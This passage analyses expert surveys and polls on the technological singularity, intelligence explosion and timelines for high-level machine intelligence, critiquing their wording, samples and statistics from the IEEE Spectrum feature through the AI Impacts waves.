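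Hawkins gave the most useful answer because he defined the singularity before rejecting it. He said that if it means intelligent machines designing more intelligent ones until intelligence rises sharply in a short time, it will never happen. His reasons were that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, not just from brain size or algorithms, and that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time, which are always limited.

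Neither reason justifies "never". A new machine doesn't have to repeat an older one's training if engineers can copy what the older one has learned, and developers now routinely do this with neural networks. Limited resources must stop the growth eventually, but machines might become far more intelligent than people before then.

Hawkins also expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing in the same issue, expected machines to become gradually more intelligent from one generation to the next, and doubted that there would be a sudden leap. Brooks called this the singularity, "a period, not an event", while Hawkins said there would be no singularity. Their forecasts differ in other ways, since Brooks thought that people would merge with their robots. But their views on machine intelligence are close, and they would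 still give opposite answers to a yes-or-no poll on whether there will be a singularity.

Pinker wrote that there is "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He pointed to domed cities and jet-pack commuting, which people imagined when he was a child but never got, and said that processing power is not a "pixie dust" that solves all problems. This objects to Kurzweil's inference that faster hardware will transform human life. Good's argument relies on better designers and does not require faster chips. Pinker may have rejected that argument too, but he gave no reason in his answer.

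Moore called himself a sceptic and admitted that he did not know why. He then said that human evolution produced much more than intellect, such as hands that can manipulate things, and that he did not see how machines would reach that level of complexity even if they became "intellectually more capable than humans". He therefore left open the possibility that machines will surpass human intellect, which matters most to Good and Chalmers. An obituary of Moore in Future Timeline (2023) called his doubts somewhat ironic, because his law had inspired so many of the singularity's enthusiasts. But he was not predicting that chips would stop improving, so his answer is not evidence against Kurzweil's curves.

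Rodgers said he did not believe in technological singularities, but he expected people to live longer and to become freer, better educated and smarter, and "exponentially so". He thus accepted a mild form of accelerating change and rejected only the name for it. His view was closer than it seems to that of Fruchterman, who found the singularity plausible in the sense that the rate of technological change would shift. Bell, whose doubt was more specific, had trouble seeing what would allow one exponential trend to follow another, as Kurzweil's account of successive computing technologies requires.

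Of the ten respondents, four rejected the singularity and four thought it at least possible. Esther Dyson, an investor, said the singularity that interested her would come from biology. Eric Hahn, another investor, talked about machine intelligence without taking a side. Hawkins would have moved from no to yes if the magazine had asked whether machines would become more intelligent than people. The editors chose whom to ask, so neither count is evidence about technologists in general.

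In 2017 IEEE Spectrum ran a similar feature, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, and this time asked when computers would be as capable as the human brain. Futurism reported on the nine answers in *Experts Weigh in on AI and the Singularity* (2017). Its headline uses the word "singularity", although the experts had answered a question about human-level AI.

### The AAAI panel, 2008 to 2009

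The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society of AI researchers. Its president in 2008, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. The participants discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in February 2009. Molecular biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering there in 1975.

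Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Unlike the editors of IEEE Spectrum, they distinguished the explosion from the singularity. They associated the singularity with Kurzweil and with hopes of a utopia, and described the intelligence explosion as the possibility that computers will one day begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves.

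This description leaves out speed, so it also fits a series of shrinking gains that adds up to little. A panelist who doubted an "intelligence explosion" might have doubted that computers would ever design better successors, or only that the process would become fast. Horvitz and Selman's summary doesn't separate these two opinions.

Some panelists noticed the problem and called for more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence. Horvitz and Selman added that technical work would probably clarify how likely each class was and what risks it carried.

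This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the group's suggestion to tell people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely. Someone can consistently believe that an explosion is improbable under every sensible definition, but they need an argument that covers all of them, and the report contains none. The closest it comes is a remark that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a good reason to expect human-level AI later, which bears on Chalmers's first premise, but it is little evidence of what would happen once such a machine existed.

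The panel was also not a poll in the usual sense. Horvitz and Selman reported no vote count, probabilities or dates, so "overall skepticism" could mean that all 25 members were sceptical or that a modest majority were. Unlike respondents to a questionnaire, the members had months to discuss the question, but they would also have influenced each other, so their opinions weren't independent.

Selman recalled in his slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*, that the panel's members had wanted careful study but saw no urgent need for action, and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work, though he gave no figure for that fraction. If he was right, opinion was already changing when the next surveys went out, regardless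 of how they worded their questions.

AAAI returned to the subject under the name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). A new presidential panel reported in March 2025, and members of the report team then discussed the development of AGI, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

### Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012 to 2013

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts without using the terms "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" or even "artificial intelligence". They explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that these terms would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They also avoided "human-level intelligence", which they found elusive and likely to provoke resistance. Bostrom also disliked the utopian connotations of "singularity".

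So they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Respondents could judge this by what a machine does, without agreeing on what intelligence is. This definition is much less demanding than the later one by Grace and colleagues, which covers every task.

One of the definition's two remaining gaps is the meaning of "most". Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should perhaps have specified whether it refers to most professions or to the professions that most people work in. Suppose a country has a hundred professions and twenty of them employ 70 per cent of its workers. A machine that can do only those twenty jobs covers the professions that most people work in but not most professions, and the reverse is true of a machine that can do only the other eighty.

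One expert also wrote to them that he or she could not say what a "typical human" is. The phrase matters because a typical human can't perform surgery. Most respondents probably thought of a typical surgeon, which sets a far higher standard.

Müller and Bostrom also let respondents see some of the charged vocabulary. They titled the questionnaire "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", and their letter to the most-cited researchers said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Anyone who read the letter could guess that the two were interested in superintelligence, which at least one of them was already known for worrying about.

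#### Four groups and their dates

Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire to four groups:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of claims that AI would progress easily
- people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012, most of whom did technical work and wanted the field to return to general intelligence
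- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers
- the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic

They asked for dates using the fixed-probabilities form. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". They then asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to judge how likely superintelligence would be to follow within two years and within thirty.

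| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
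| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

All dates and probabilities in the table are medians. People usually quote the overall 50% year of 2040, but three of the four groups gave 2048 or 2050. The AGI conference group, whose median was 2040, supplied 42 per cent of the replies and pulled the overall median down to the same year. The median of the four group medians, which gives each group equal weight, is 2049. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised both the AGI conferences and the theory conference, so about two-thirds of the replies came from people who knew who was asking.

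The average 50% year was 2081, more than forty years after the median, because a few respondents chose years in the distant future. Seven people answered "never" for the 50% mark and 28 for the 90% mark. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. If they also left them out of the medians, the median 90% year is too early, because including the 28 would move the median fourteen places later in the ordered list of 170 answers.

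All four 10% years have now passed without HLMI. This is little evidence against the respondents' forecasts, since events with a one-in-ten chance usually don't happen.

#### Who did not answer, and who may have misread

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the theory conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. If many non-respondents agreed with him, the published dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom tried to check this by pressing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply. Three did, and none gave an unusually late 50 per cent date compared with the average for their group.

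That doesn't remove the worry, as Müller and Bostrom recognised when they called the sample too small for a confident judgment. The other 25 still refused, and someone with Dreyfus's opinion is more likely to be among them than among the three who gave in. Of the 100 most-cited authors, 71 did not answer the original questionnaire, so the median of the 29 who did may be quite far from the view of the whole group.

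Müller and Bostrom began by asking which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, partly to make respondents think about what it would involve before they gave a date. Respondents ticked cognitive science most often, at 48 per cent, and neural networks came fourth, at 40 per cent. But about 18 per cent, or thirty people, also ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, that means HLMI will never exist, yet only two people ticked "never" for the 10 per cent mark. Most of the thirty must have meant something weaker or misread the option. The survey's other answers may contain similar mistakes that are harder to spot.

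Müller and Bostrom also published results from a vote held in 2006 at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 said never and another 50 said in more than fifty years. Six years later, only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents answered "never" for the 50 per cent mark. The audience and the form of the question also differed, but the words "every other aspect" probably account for some of the gap, because a machine might do most jobs well and still lack some aspect of human intelligence, such as a sense of humour.

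#### Why the two-year and thirty-year questions come closer to an explosion

The date by which someone expects HLMI doesn't show whether they expect an intelligence explosion. Two people who both expect human-level machines in 2040 give the same answer, even if one expects superintelligence a week later and the other doesn't expect it before 2300. The follow-up questions distinguish them by covering a set period after HLMI arrives, so the answers are about how quickly superintelligence would follow.

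Müller and Bostrom defined the end point as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". To get there from HLMI, machines have to go from a typical human's performance to far beyond the best human's. Doing this within two years would be extraordinarily fast, but doing it within thirty might not require any acceleration. In the example of a linear takeover, where the most capable adult scored 105, machines that gain one point a year would go from 100 to 130 in thirty years.

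Someone who expects an explosion as soon as HLMI exists should give superintelligence nearly the same probability within two years as within thirty, while someone who expects steady progress should give a low probability for two years and a much higher one for thirty. A useful benchmark between them is a chance that stays the same every year until superintelligence arrives. If the chance within thirty years is 75 per cent, this benchmark gives about 9 per cent for the first two years, close to the median answer of 10 per cent.

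The same calculation gives 14 per cent for the AGI conferences, whose median was 15, and about 5 per cent for both the Greek association and the most-cited authors, whose medians were 5. Only the theory conference differs much, with a median of 10 per cent against a benchmark of 6. So even the AGI group, which was the most confident that superintelligence would follow within thirty years, did not typically expect it to come in a burst right after HLMI.

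The average answer to the two-year question was 19 per cent, nearly twice the median, so a minority gave much higher probabilities. The medians of separate questions can also come from different people. Müller and Bostrom put the raw answers online, where a researcher could compare each person's answers to both questions.

Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. That fits the AGI group, which gave it a 90 per cent chance, but the most-cited authors gave it only 50 per cent. A typical member of the most-cited group would also give a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2050. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 25 per cent that HLMI arrives by 2050 and superintelligence follows within thirty years. The group gave superintelligence within two years of HLMI a 5 per cent chance, so the equivalent figure is 2.5 per cent.

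Even the two-year question is only an indirect measure of belief in an intelligence explosion, because it doesn't specify the cause. Superintelligence might follow HLMI quickly because machines redesign themselves, or because a company buys a hundred times as many chips. The two-year limit could also exclude an explosion that starts late, such as one that begins ten years after HLMI and lasts six months.

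### Etzioni's single question, 2016

Oren Etzioni, who then headed an AI research institute founded by Paul Allen, suspected that Müller and Bostrom had not reached the leading AI researchers. He had served on the AAAI panel in 2008–09. In March 2016 he had AAAI send an anonymous question to 193 of its fellows, whom the society elects for significant and sustained contributions to AI. As he reported in MIT Technology Review (2016), the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied.

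AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the four possible answers and their shares:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that definition, 92.5 per cent of the fellows expected superintelligence either beyond the horizon or never. He concluded that most experts did not see it as a threat to humanity.

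Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They reached that figure by adding the 54 fellows in the third row to the 6 who gave an earlier date, whereas Etzioni had added them to the 20 who said never.

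"Inevitable" is too strong, because a fellow who picks a period might still think there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence never comes. But the headline does show how easily the data could be turned around, which is why Dafoe and Russell offered it. They objected mainly to the step from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat". Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried about the risk. They also pointed out that Bostrom thought the earlier survey's results gave too little probability to late dates. By Etzioni's reasoning, neither Russell nor Bostrom would count as believing that superintelligence is a threat.

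Müller and Bostrom's data support Dafoe and Russell here, because they asked about harm separately. On average, the most-cited authors put a 21 per cent chance on the long-run effect of HLMI being bad, including 8 per cent for an existential catastrophe. The same group gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, so researchers can evidently see a substantial risk in something they believe is decades away.

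Etzioni did have evidence against a different claim, that leading researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was imminent. None of the 80 fellows expected it within ten years, and only six expected it within 25. Whether people should start preparing for something 30 or 40 years away depends on how long the preparation takes, which the poll did not cover.

The four answers also reveal very little about what each fellow believed. Because Etzioni asked for a period and not a probability, a fellow who saw a 45 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and one who saw a 1 per cent chance would probably both have chosen "more than 25 years". A fellow who expected it in 2042 would probably also have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in the year 4000.

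For the same reason, Etzioni's result doesn't contradict the survey he set out to correct. Almost anyone with the views that Müller and Bostrom had reported would have chosen "more than 25 years", as two-thirds of the fellows did. Suppose a fellow agreed with the most-cited authors that HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and believed that superintelligence would follow on the same day. Her 50% year for superintelligence would still be 34 years after Etzioni's poll. The AGI group's date for HLMI, 2040, was only 24 years away, but a two-year delay between HLMI and superintelligence would lead to the same answer.

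### Separating the word from the event

At first sight, experts reject the singularity when asked about it by name but accept much of it when given a description. Four of the magazine's ten technologists dismissed it, and the AAAI panel was sceptical. But only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents answered "never" when asked by what year high-level machine intelligence would be 50 per cent likely to exist, and three-quarters of the fellows Etzioni polled chose a period for the arrival of superintelligence rather than "never".

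The wording could produce such a contrast in two ways. The word "singularity" might put off people who expect the event itself, because they associate the word with immortality and religion, as Rodgers may have done. Or the definitions might describe an easier event. A machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person is much less than runaway growth in intelligence, so Hawkins was consistent when he accepted more-than-human machines and rejected the singularity, and he objected to the idea rather than the word. Müller and Bostrom coined a new term because they worried about the label, but they did not test whether the change made any difference.

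The polls can't separate these two effects or rule out others. An editor chose the ten technologists, while Etzioni's fellows all held the same honour from one society. Seven years passed between the AAAI panel and Etzioni's poll, and Selman says many researchers changed their minds in that time. The panel and the fellows are the most comparable, since both were groups of eminent AI researchers and Etzioni himself was on the panel. But the panel doubted an intelligence explosion, while the fellows were asked about superintelligence, which could arrive without one.

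An older survey that Müller and Bostrom summarise avoids some of these problems. Baum and Goertzel asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence about several milestones. The 50% year was 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The sample is tiny, but the same people answered at the same time, so the fifteen-year spread must come from differences between the milestones.

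To measure the effect of the word "singularity", researchers would have to describe the same event to everyone but call it a singularity in only a randomly chosen half of the questionnaires. They would need more people than any of these polls had. If Etzioni had split his 80 replies into two halves, and 50 per cent of one half and 70 per cent of the other had said yes, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 21 percentage points, so even that 20-point gap could have been due to chance.

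## The AI Impacts surveys: three questions about an intelligence explosion

In 2016, AI Impacts and several academic collaborators began a series of surveys that asked AI researchers whether AI's work on AI would speed up progress. Further waves followed in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The last had 1,580 respondents, and its results came out in September 2026. This section compares answers from the first three waves.

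### The respondents and the definition of HLMI

The organisers invited people who had recently published at leading venues for AI research. In 2016, they contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 replied (21 per cent) (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), they contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences, and 738 replied (17 per cent). In 2023, they added four more venues, and 2,778 people responded (15 per cent).

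Far fewer people than these totals answered the questions about an intelligence explosion. To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, the organisers gave each respondent a random selection of questions. In 2023 only about 300 people, or 11 per cent of respondents, answered the explosion questions, fewer than in 2022. Random selection does not bias the results, but the smaller sample makes them less precise. A percentage based on 300 people has a margin of error of up to 6 points, compared with 2 points for the full sample.

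The organisers based their definition of HLMI on Müller and Bostrom's but made it stricter. It covers every task instead of most professions, and it requires machines to be cheaper than people. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they made the change partly because they feared that people had taken the earlier definition to mean a fairly low level of performance. They also told respondents to ignore advantages that come only from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror.

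The stricter definition affects the expected date of HLMI, and it also means that an intelligence explosion could be over before HLMI exists. Suppose machines take over AI research in 2040 but can't rewire an old house as well as an electrician until 2046. The feedback loop might make technological progress ten times faster by 2043, three years before HLMI. Someone who expects this could say that a further dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI is unlikely. Her answer would look like scepticism, although she expects the explosion earlier than most people do.

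### What the three questions ask about

The questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* has a block of three questions labelled "Intelligence explosion". The label was probably visible only to the organisers, and none of the questions contains the phrase, so few respondents are likely to have reacted to the term itself.

| Question | Starting point | What has to happen | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
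| Speed-up | HLMI exists | Technology worldwide improves dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast | Machine intelligence |
| Superiority | HLMI exists | Machines are vastly more capable or vastly cheaper than people at all professions | Not specified |
| Argument | AI systems do nearly all research and development | Technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years | A feedback loop in which better AI speeds up further progress in AI |

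For the speed-up and superiority questions, respondents gave the probability that the event would happen within two years of HLMI and within thirty years. For the argument question, they read a two-sentence argument introduced by "Some people have argued the following" and chose one of five bands for how likely it was to be "broadly correct", from "quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "quite likely (81-100%)".

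The speed-up question is about accelerating change caused by machine intelligence, but the machines don't have to improve themselves. If companies ran a hundred million copies of the first HLMI system as researchers and never built a better one, technology could still advance ten times as fast because there would be far more researchers. Hanson's mass-produced machine workers would have a similar effect on the economy. There is no agreed measure of how fast the world's technology improves, so respondents had to decide for themselves what "ten times as fast" would look like.

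Only the superiority question is about the machines' own abilities, and even here a lower price is enough for a yes. If HLMI cost $50 an hour when it first appeared and five cents an hour two years later because chips had become cheaper, the machines would be "vastly cheaper" than people without having become any more intelligent. But the question is also very demanding, because it covers all professions. If machines were far better than any human physicist but only slightly better and cheaper than a plumber, the answer would be no.

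Of the three questions, the argument question comes closest to Good's intelligence explosion. It is the only one that describes AI's work on AI as the cause, and it specifies how large the effect is and how quickly it arrives. But the effect is faster technological progress rather than more intelligent machines. Someone could accept the whole argument and still believe that the machines' abilities will level off once they have made research ten times faster.

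The speed-up and superiority questions are about different events, so a respondent can consistently give them very different probabilities. A world full of machine researchers as capable as human ones would count as a speed-up but might not count as superiority. In an appendix on the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues instead describe the questions as two framings of one question about an intelligence explosion. Two such framings would have to be about the same event, as the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms are.

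### The answers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The table shows the median answer in each wave, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Speed-up within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Superiority within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
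| Superiority within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| Argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

The organisers' descriptions of these results leave quite different impressions, mainly because they emphasise different medians. In 2017, Grace and colleagues wrote that respondents saw explosive progress after HLMI as "possible but improbable", citing the two-year medians of 10 and 20 per cent. In its summary of the 2022 wave, AI Impacts wrote that the typical respondent gave the argument about an even chance and thought that both superiority and a speed-up would probably come within thirty years. The medians were the same in both waves, except that the one for superiority within thirty years rose from 50 to 60 per cent.

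A typical respondent doubted that either event would happen within two years but thought a speed-up was likely within thirty. Both answers are compatible with an intelligence explosion that starts late and with steady progress that never becomes explosive.

#### Sooner than a steady chance would imply

The median answers for the first two years were higher than the benchmark of a steady yearly chance, applied earlier to Müller and Bostrom's survey, would imply. On that benchmark, an 80 per cent chance of a speed-up within thirty years implies about 10 per cent within the first two, but the median answer was 20 per cent. For superiority, a 60 per cent chance within thirty years implies about 6 per cent within the first two, and the median was 10 per cent.

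Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave the first two years almost exactly the probability that a steady chance would imply. The AI Impacts respondents gave them up to twice that probability, so they leaned somewhat towards a burst soon after HLMI. Part of the difference may come from rounding, since someone who thinks the chance is 6 per cent may well write 10.

The answers varied widely around the medians. For superiority within two years, a quarter of the 2016 respondents gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. For a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 50 per cent, so a quarter of the respondents thought it at least as likely as not.

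#### Who accepted the argument

AI Impacts gives the full spread of answers to the argument question for the 2022 survey. The 2016 figures below come from the paper by Grace and colleagues.

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
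| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% |

In 2022, 33 per cent of respondents found the argument likely, 21 per cent gave it an about even chance, and 46 per cent found it unlikely. The organisers' summary combines the first two groups and correctly reports that 54 per cent gave the argument an about even chance or better. Adding the middle group to those who found it unlikely would show that 67 per cent gave it an about even chance at best. Etzioni's poll had the same ambiguity, since its largest group of answers could support either conclusion.

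The 2016 median nearly fell in a lower band. In the paper's figures, exactly half of the respondents chose one of the two bottom bands, so the median lies on the border between "unlikely" and "about even". AI Impacts' later figures for the same wave put 49 per cent in those bands and 51 per cent in the upper three. With 232 respondents, one percentage point is two or three people, so a few answers determined which of the two bands the median fell in.

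If respondents had no opinion and picked bands at random, the median would also fall in the middle band, and about 60 per cent would choose "about even" or higher, which is more than actually did so in 2022. The real answers were not random, since only 7 per cent chose the top band, "quite likely", compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. That low share is the clearest result of the 2022 question. Nearly three times as many researchers were confident that the argument was wrong as were confident that it was right.

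#### How stable the opinions were

Grace and colleagues call the results "remarkably stable" since 2016, even though ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 waves and respondents' forecasts for HLMI moved earlier by thirteen years. Researchers seem to expect HLMI sooner without having changed their views on what would follow.

The medians may exaggerate this stability. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who found the argument "likely" rose from 17 to 26 per cent and the share who found it "quite likely" fell from 12 to 7, while the median stayed in the same band. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band, the average rises only from about 43 to 45 per cent. Opinion had become less extreme at both ends, which a median cannot show. Medians of probabilities can also miss changes because many people answer in multiples of ten, and a large group of identical answers can keep the median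 the same while the answers around it change.

The organisers also tried to follow individuals. In 2022 they contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey, or a similar one run by another team in 2019, and asked those who took part the same questions as before. Comparing their answers could show whether people had kept their opinions or changes in opposite directions had cancelled out.

### One respondent, three answers

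A researcher could consistently give a 70 per cent chance that the feedback argument is broadly correct and a 10 per cent chance of superiority within two years of HLMI. A journalist who saw only her first answer would think she believed in an intelligence explosion, and one who saw only the second would think she was a sceptic.

She first notes that the argument applies when AI systems already do nearly all research and development. HLMI requires only that they be able to, because respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption. Laboratories might need several years to reorganise their work around the new machines. The argument also allows almost five years for the speed-up, while the question allows two. So even if the argument is correct, she thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI. If it is wrong, she expects no such speed-up. Multiplying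 her 70 per cent probability that the argument is correct by 30 per cent gives 21 per cent, and she writes 20.

She also doubts that faster technology would immediately make machines vastly better at every profession, because surgical robots would still need trials and repair robots would still have to be built. She gives such superiority a 50 per cent chance if the speed-up happens and no chance if it doesn't. Half of 21 per cent is about 10 per cent, her answer to the superiority question. Her two-year answers now match the medians in all three waves.

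A respondent can also give an 80 per cent chance of a speed-up within thirty years but only a 70 per cent chance that the argument is correct. Technological progress might become ten times faster over three decades because companies gradually employ more machine researchers, without the five-year burst that the argument describes.

The opposite combination is also possible. A colleague who thinks that research has steeply diminishing returns might give the argument a 10 per cent chance of being correct. If he also expects the price of computing to collapse, he could give machines a 70 per cent chance of becoming vastly cheaper than people within two years, even though he does not expect them to become much more intelligent.

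Researchers can find out how common such combinations are. AI Impacts calculated correlations between the 2016 answers of people who received more than one of the questions, and Grace and colleagues have put anonymised data from the later waves online. Counting the respondents who found the argument likely and also gave high probabilities for both two-year events would measure belief in an intelligence explosion better than any of the separate medians.

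### How the wording may have raised agreement

In the second sentence of the argument, the feedback loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". The word "could" makes this much easier to accept than a forecast. If two respondents both think such a speed-up has a one-in-ten chance, one may agree that it could happen and choose "quite likely", while the other may read the sentence as a prediction and choose "quite unlikely".

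The phrase "broadly correct" adds to the problem because the argument contains two claims. The first is that better AI will speed up research if AI does nearly all of it, which is hard to deny. The second is that this could make progress ten times faster within five years, which is much more controversial. A respondent who accepts the first claim but expects progress to become only three times faster has to decide whether the argument is still broadly correct. If many such respondents said yes, the answers overstate support for an explosion.

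Respondents also read an argument for the feedback loop but none against it. The question doesn't mention that ideas may get harder to find, or that researchers may have to wait for experiments and new chips. AI researchers know from their own work that experiments take time, so they may have thought of this objection themselves, but they had only a few seconds or minutes for each question.

Other features of the wording may have reduced agreement instead. The argument requires a speed-up of more than tenfold in less than five years, so someone who expects a fivefold speed-up over ten years could reasonably reject it. Attributing the argument to "some people" may also have made it sound like a fringe opinion. The overall effect of the wording is therefore uncertain, although the word "could" and the lack of objections seem to me the most likely sources of a large bias.

 

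Grace and colleagues report tests of other wordings in the 2023 survey, but none for the argument question. In one test, half of the respondents saw a definition of AI safety research with an extra example about bias in AI models, which made no significant difference to their answers.

The questions about human extinction are a more worrying precedent. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Others gave the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the first. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be chance, or that people had judged the more specific event by how typical it seemed. The 2023 survey found the same medians in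 much larger groups of 1,321 and 661 people, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. If naming a cause can make an outcome seem more probable, the feedback loop in the argument question may have had a similar effect.

The organisers could easily test the effect of the wording by giving half of the respondents the present version and the other half a version with "would" in place of "could", or with a sentence that states the main objection. If they split the roughly 300 people who answered in 2023, they could detect only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more. If they asked all 2,778 respondents, they could detect a difference as small as about 4 points.

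### Criticism of the sample

A 2024 Scientific American article criticised the survey's sample and response rate. More than four-fifths of the people contacted in 2022 and 2023 did not reply, so how well the results represent the whole group depends heavily on what those people think. For example, 54 per cent of the 2022 respondents gave the argument at least an "about even chance". If 40 per cent of those who didn't reply would have said the same, the figure for everyone contacted would be 42 per cent.

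Grace and colleagues answer that 15 per cent is normal for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 per cent. This shows that the organisers did not recruit unusually badly, but the people who replied may still think differently from those who did not.

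The researchers' better evidence comes from comparing respondents with non-respondents. For the 2023 wave, they looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely. The 2016 respondents had spent less time in the field than non-respondents, 8.6 years compared with 11.1, and had fewer citations on average.

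The organisers found that most of these characteristics had little connection with what respondents believed about the arrival of HLMI or its overall effects, but they did not check the explosion questions. The shortage of people from industry may matter more for those questions than for the rest of the survey, because many people in industry work at the companies that build the most capable systems and can see how much those systems help with AI research. They may also have commercial reasons to be optimistic about it, so including more of them would not necessarily make the answers more accurate.

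Another possible bias is that people with a strong interest in advanced AI were more willing to take part. The organisers kept the invitation vague to prevent this, but their emails linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out what the questions were like. The organisers point out that only 7.6 per cent of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, but this figure excludes those who chose the next answer down, "a lot". In 2016, 8 per cent had thought about it "a great deal" and another 31 per cent "a lot", so nearly two-fifths of that sample had a considerable interest in the subject.

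Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers would have limited expertise on some of these questions. They know how people improve AI systems, which bears on the feedback argument. But the speed-up question covers all technology, including medicine, energy and manufacturing, where progress may depend on clinical trials, construction and regulation. AI researchers have no special knowledge of the delays these cause, and the organisers did not survey the engineers and economists who study them.

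## When machines will outperform people: how the description moves the date

In the AI Impacts surveys, the organisers randomly assigned respondents different versions of some questions, so a biased sample cannot explain why the versions got different answers. The biggest difference they found was between the answers for two descriptions of machines that outperform people at everything.

### Every task or every occupation

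In each wave, most respondents forecast when HLMI, which covers every task, would arrive. A smaller random group instead forecast the full automation of labor, which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when unaided machines can do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore the advantages of being human and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

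| Wave | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
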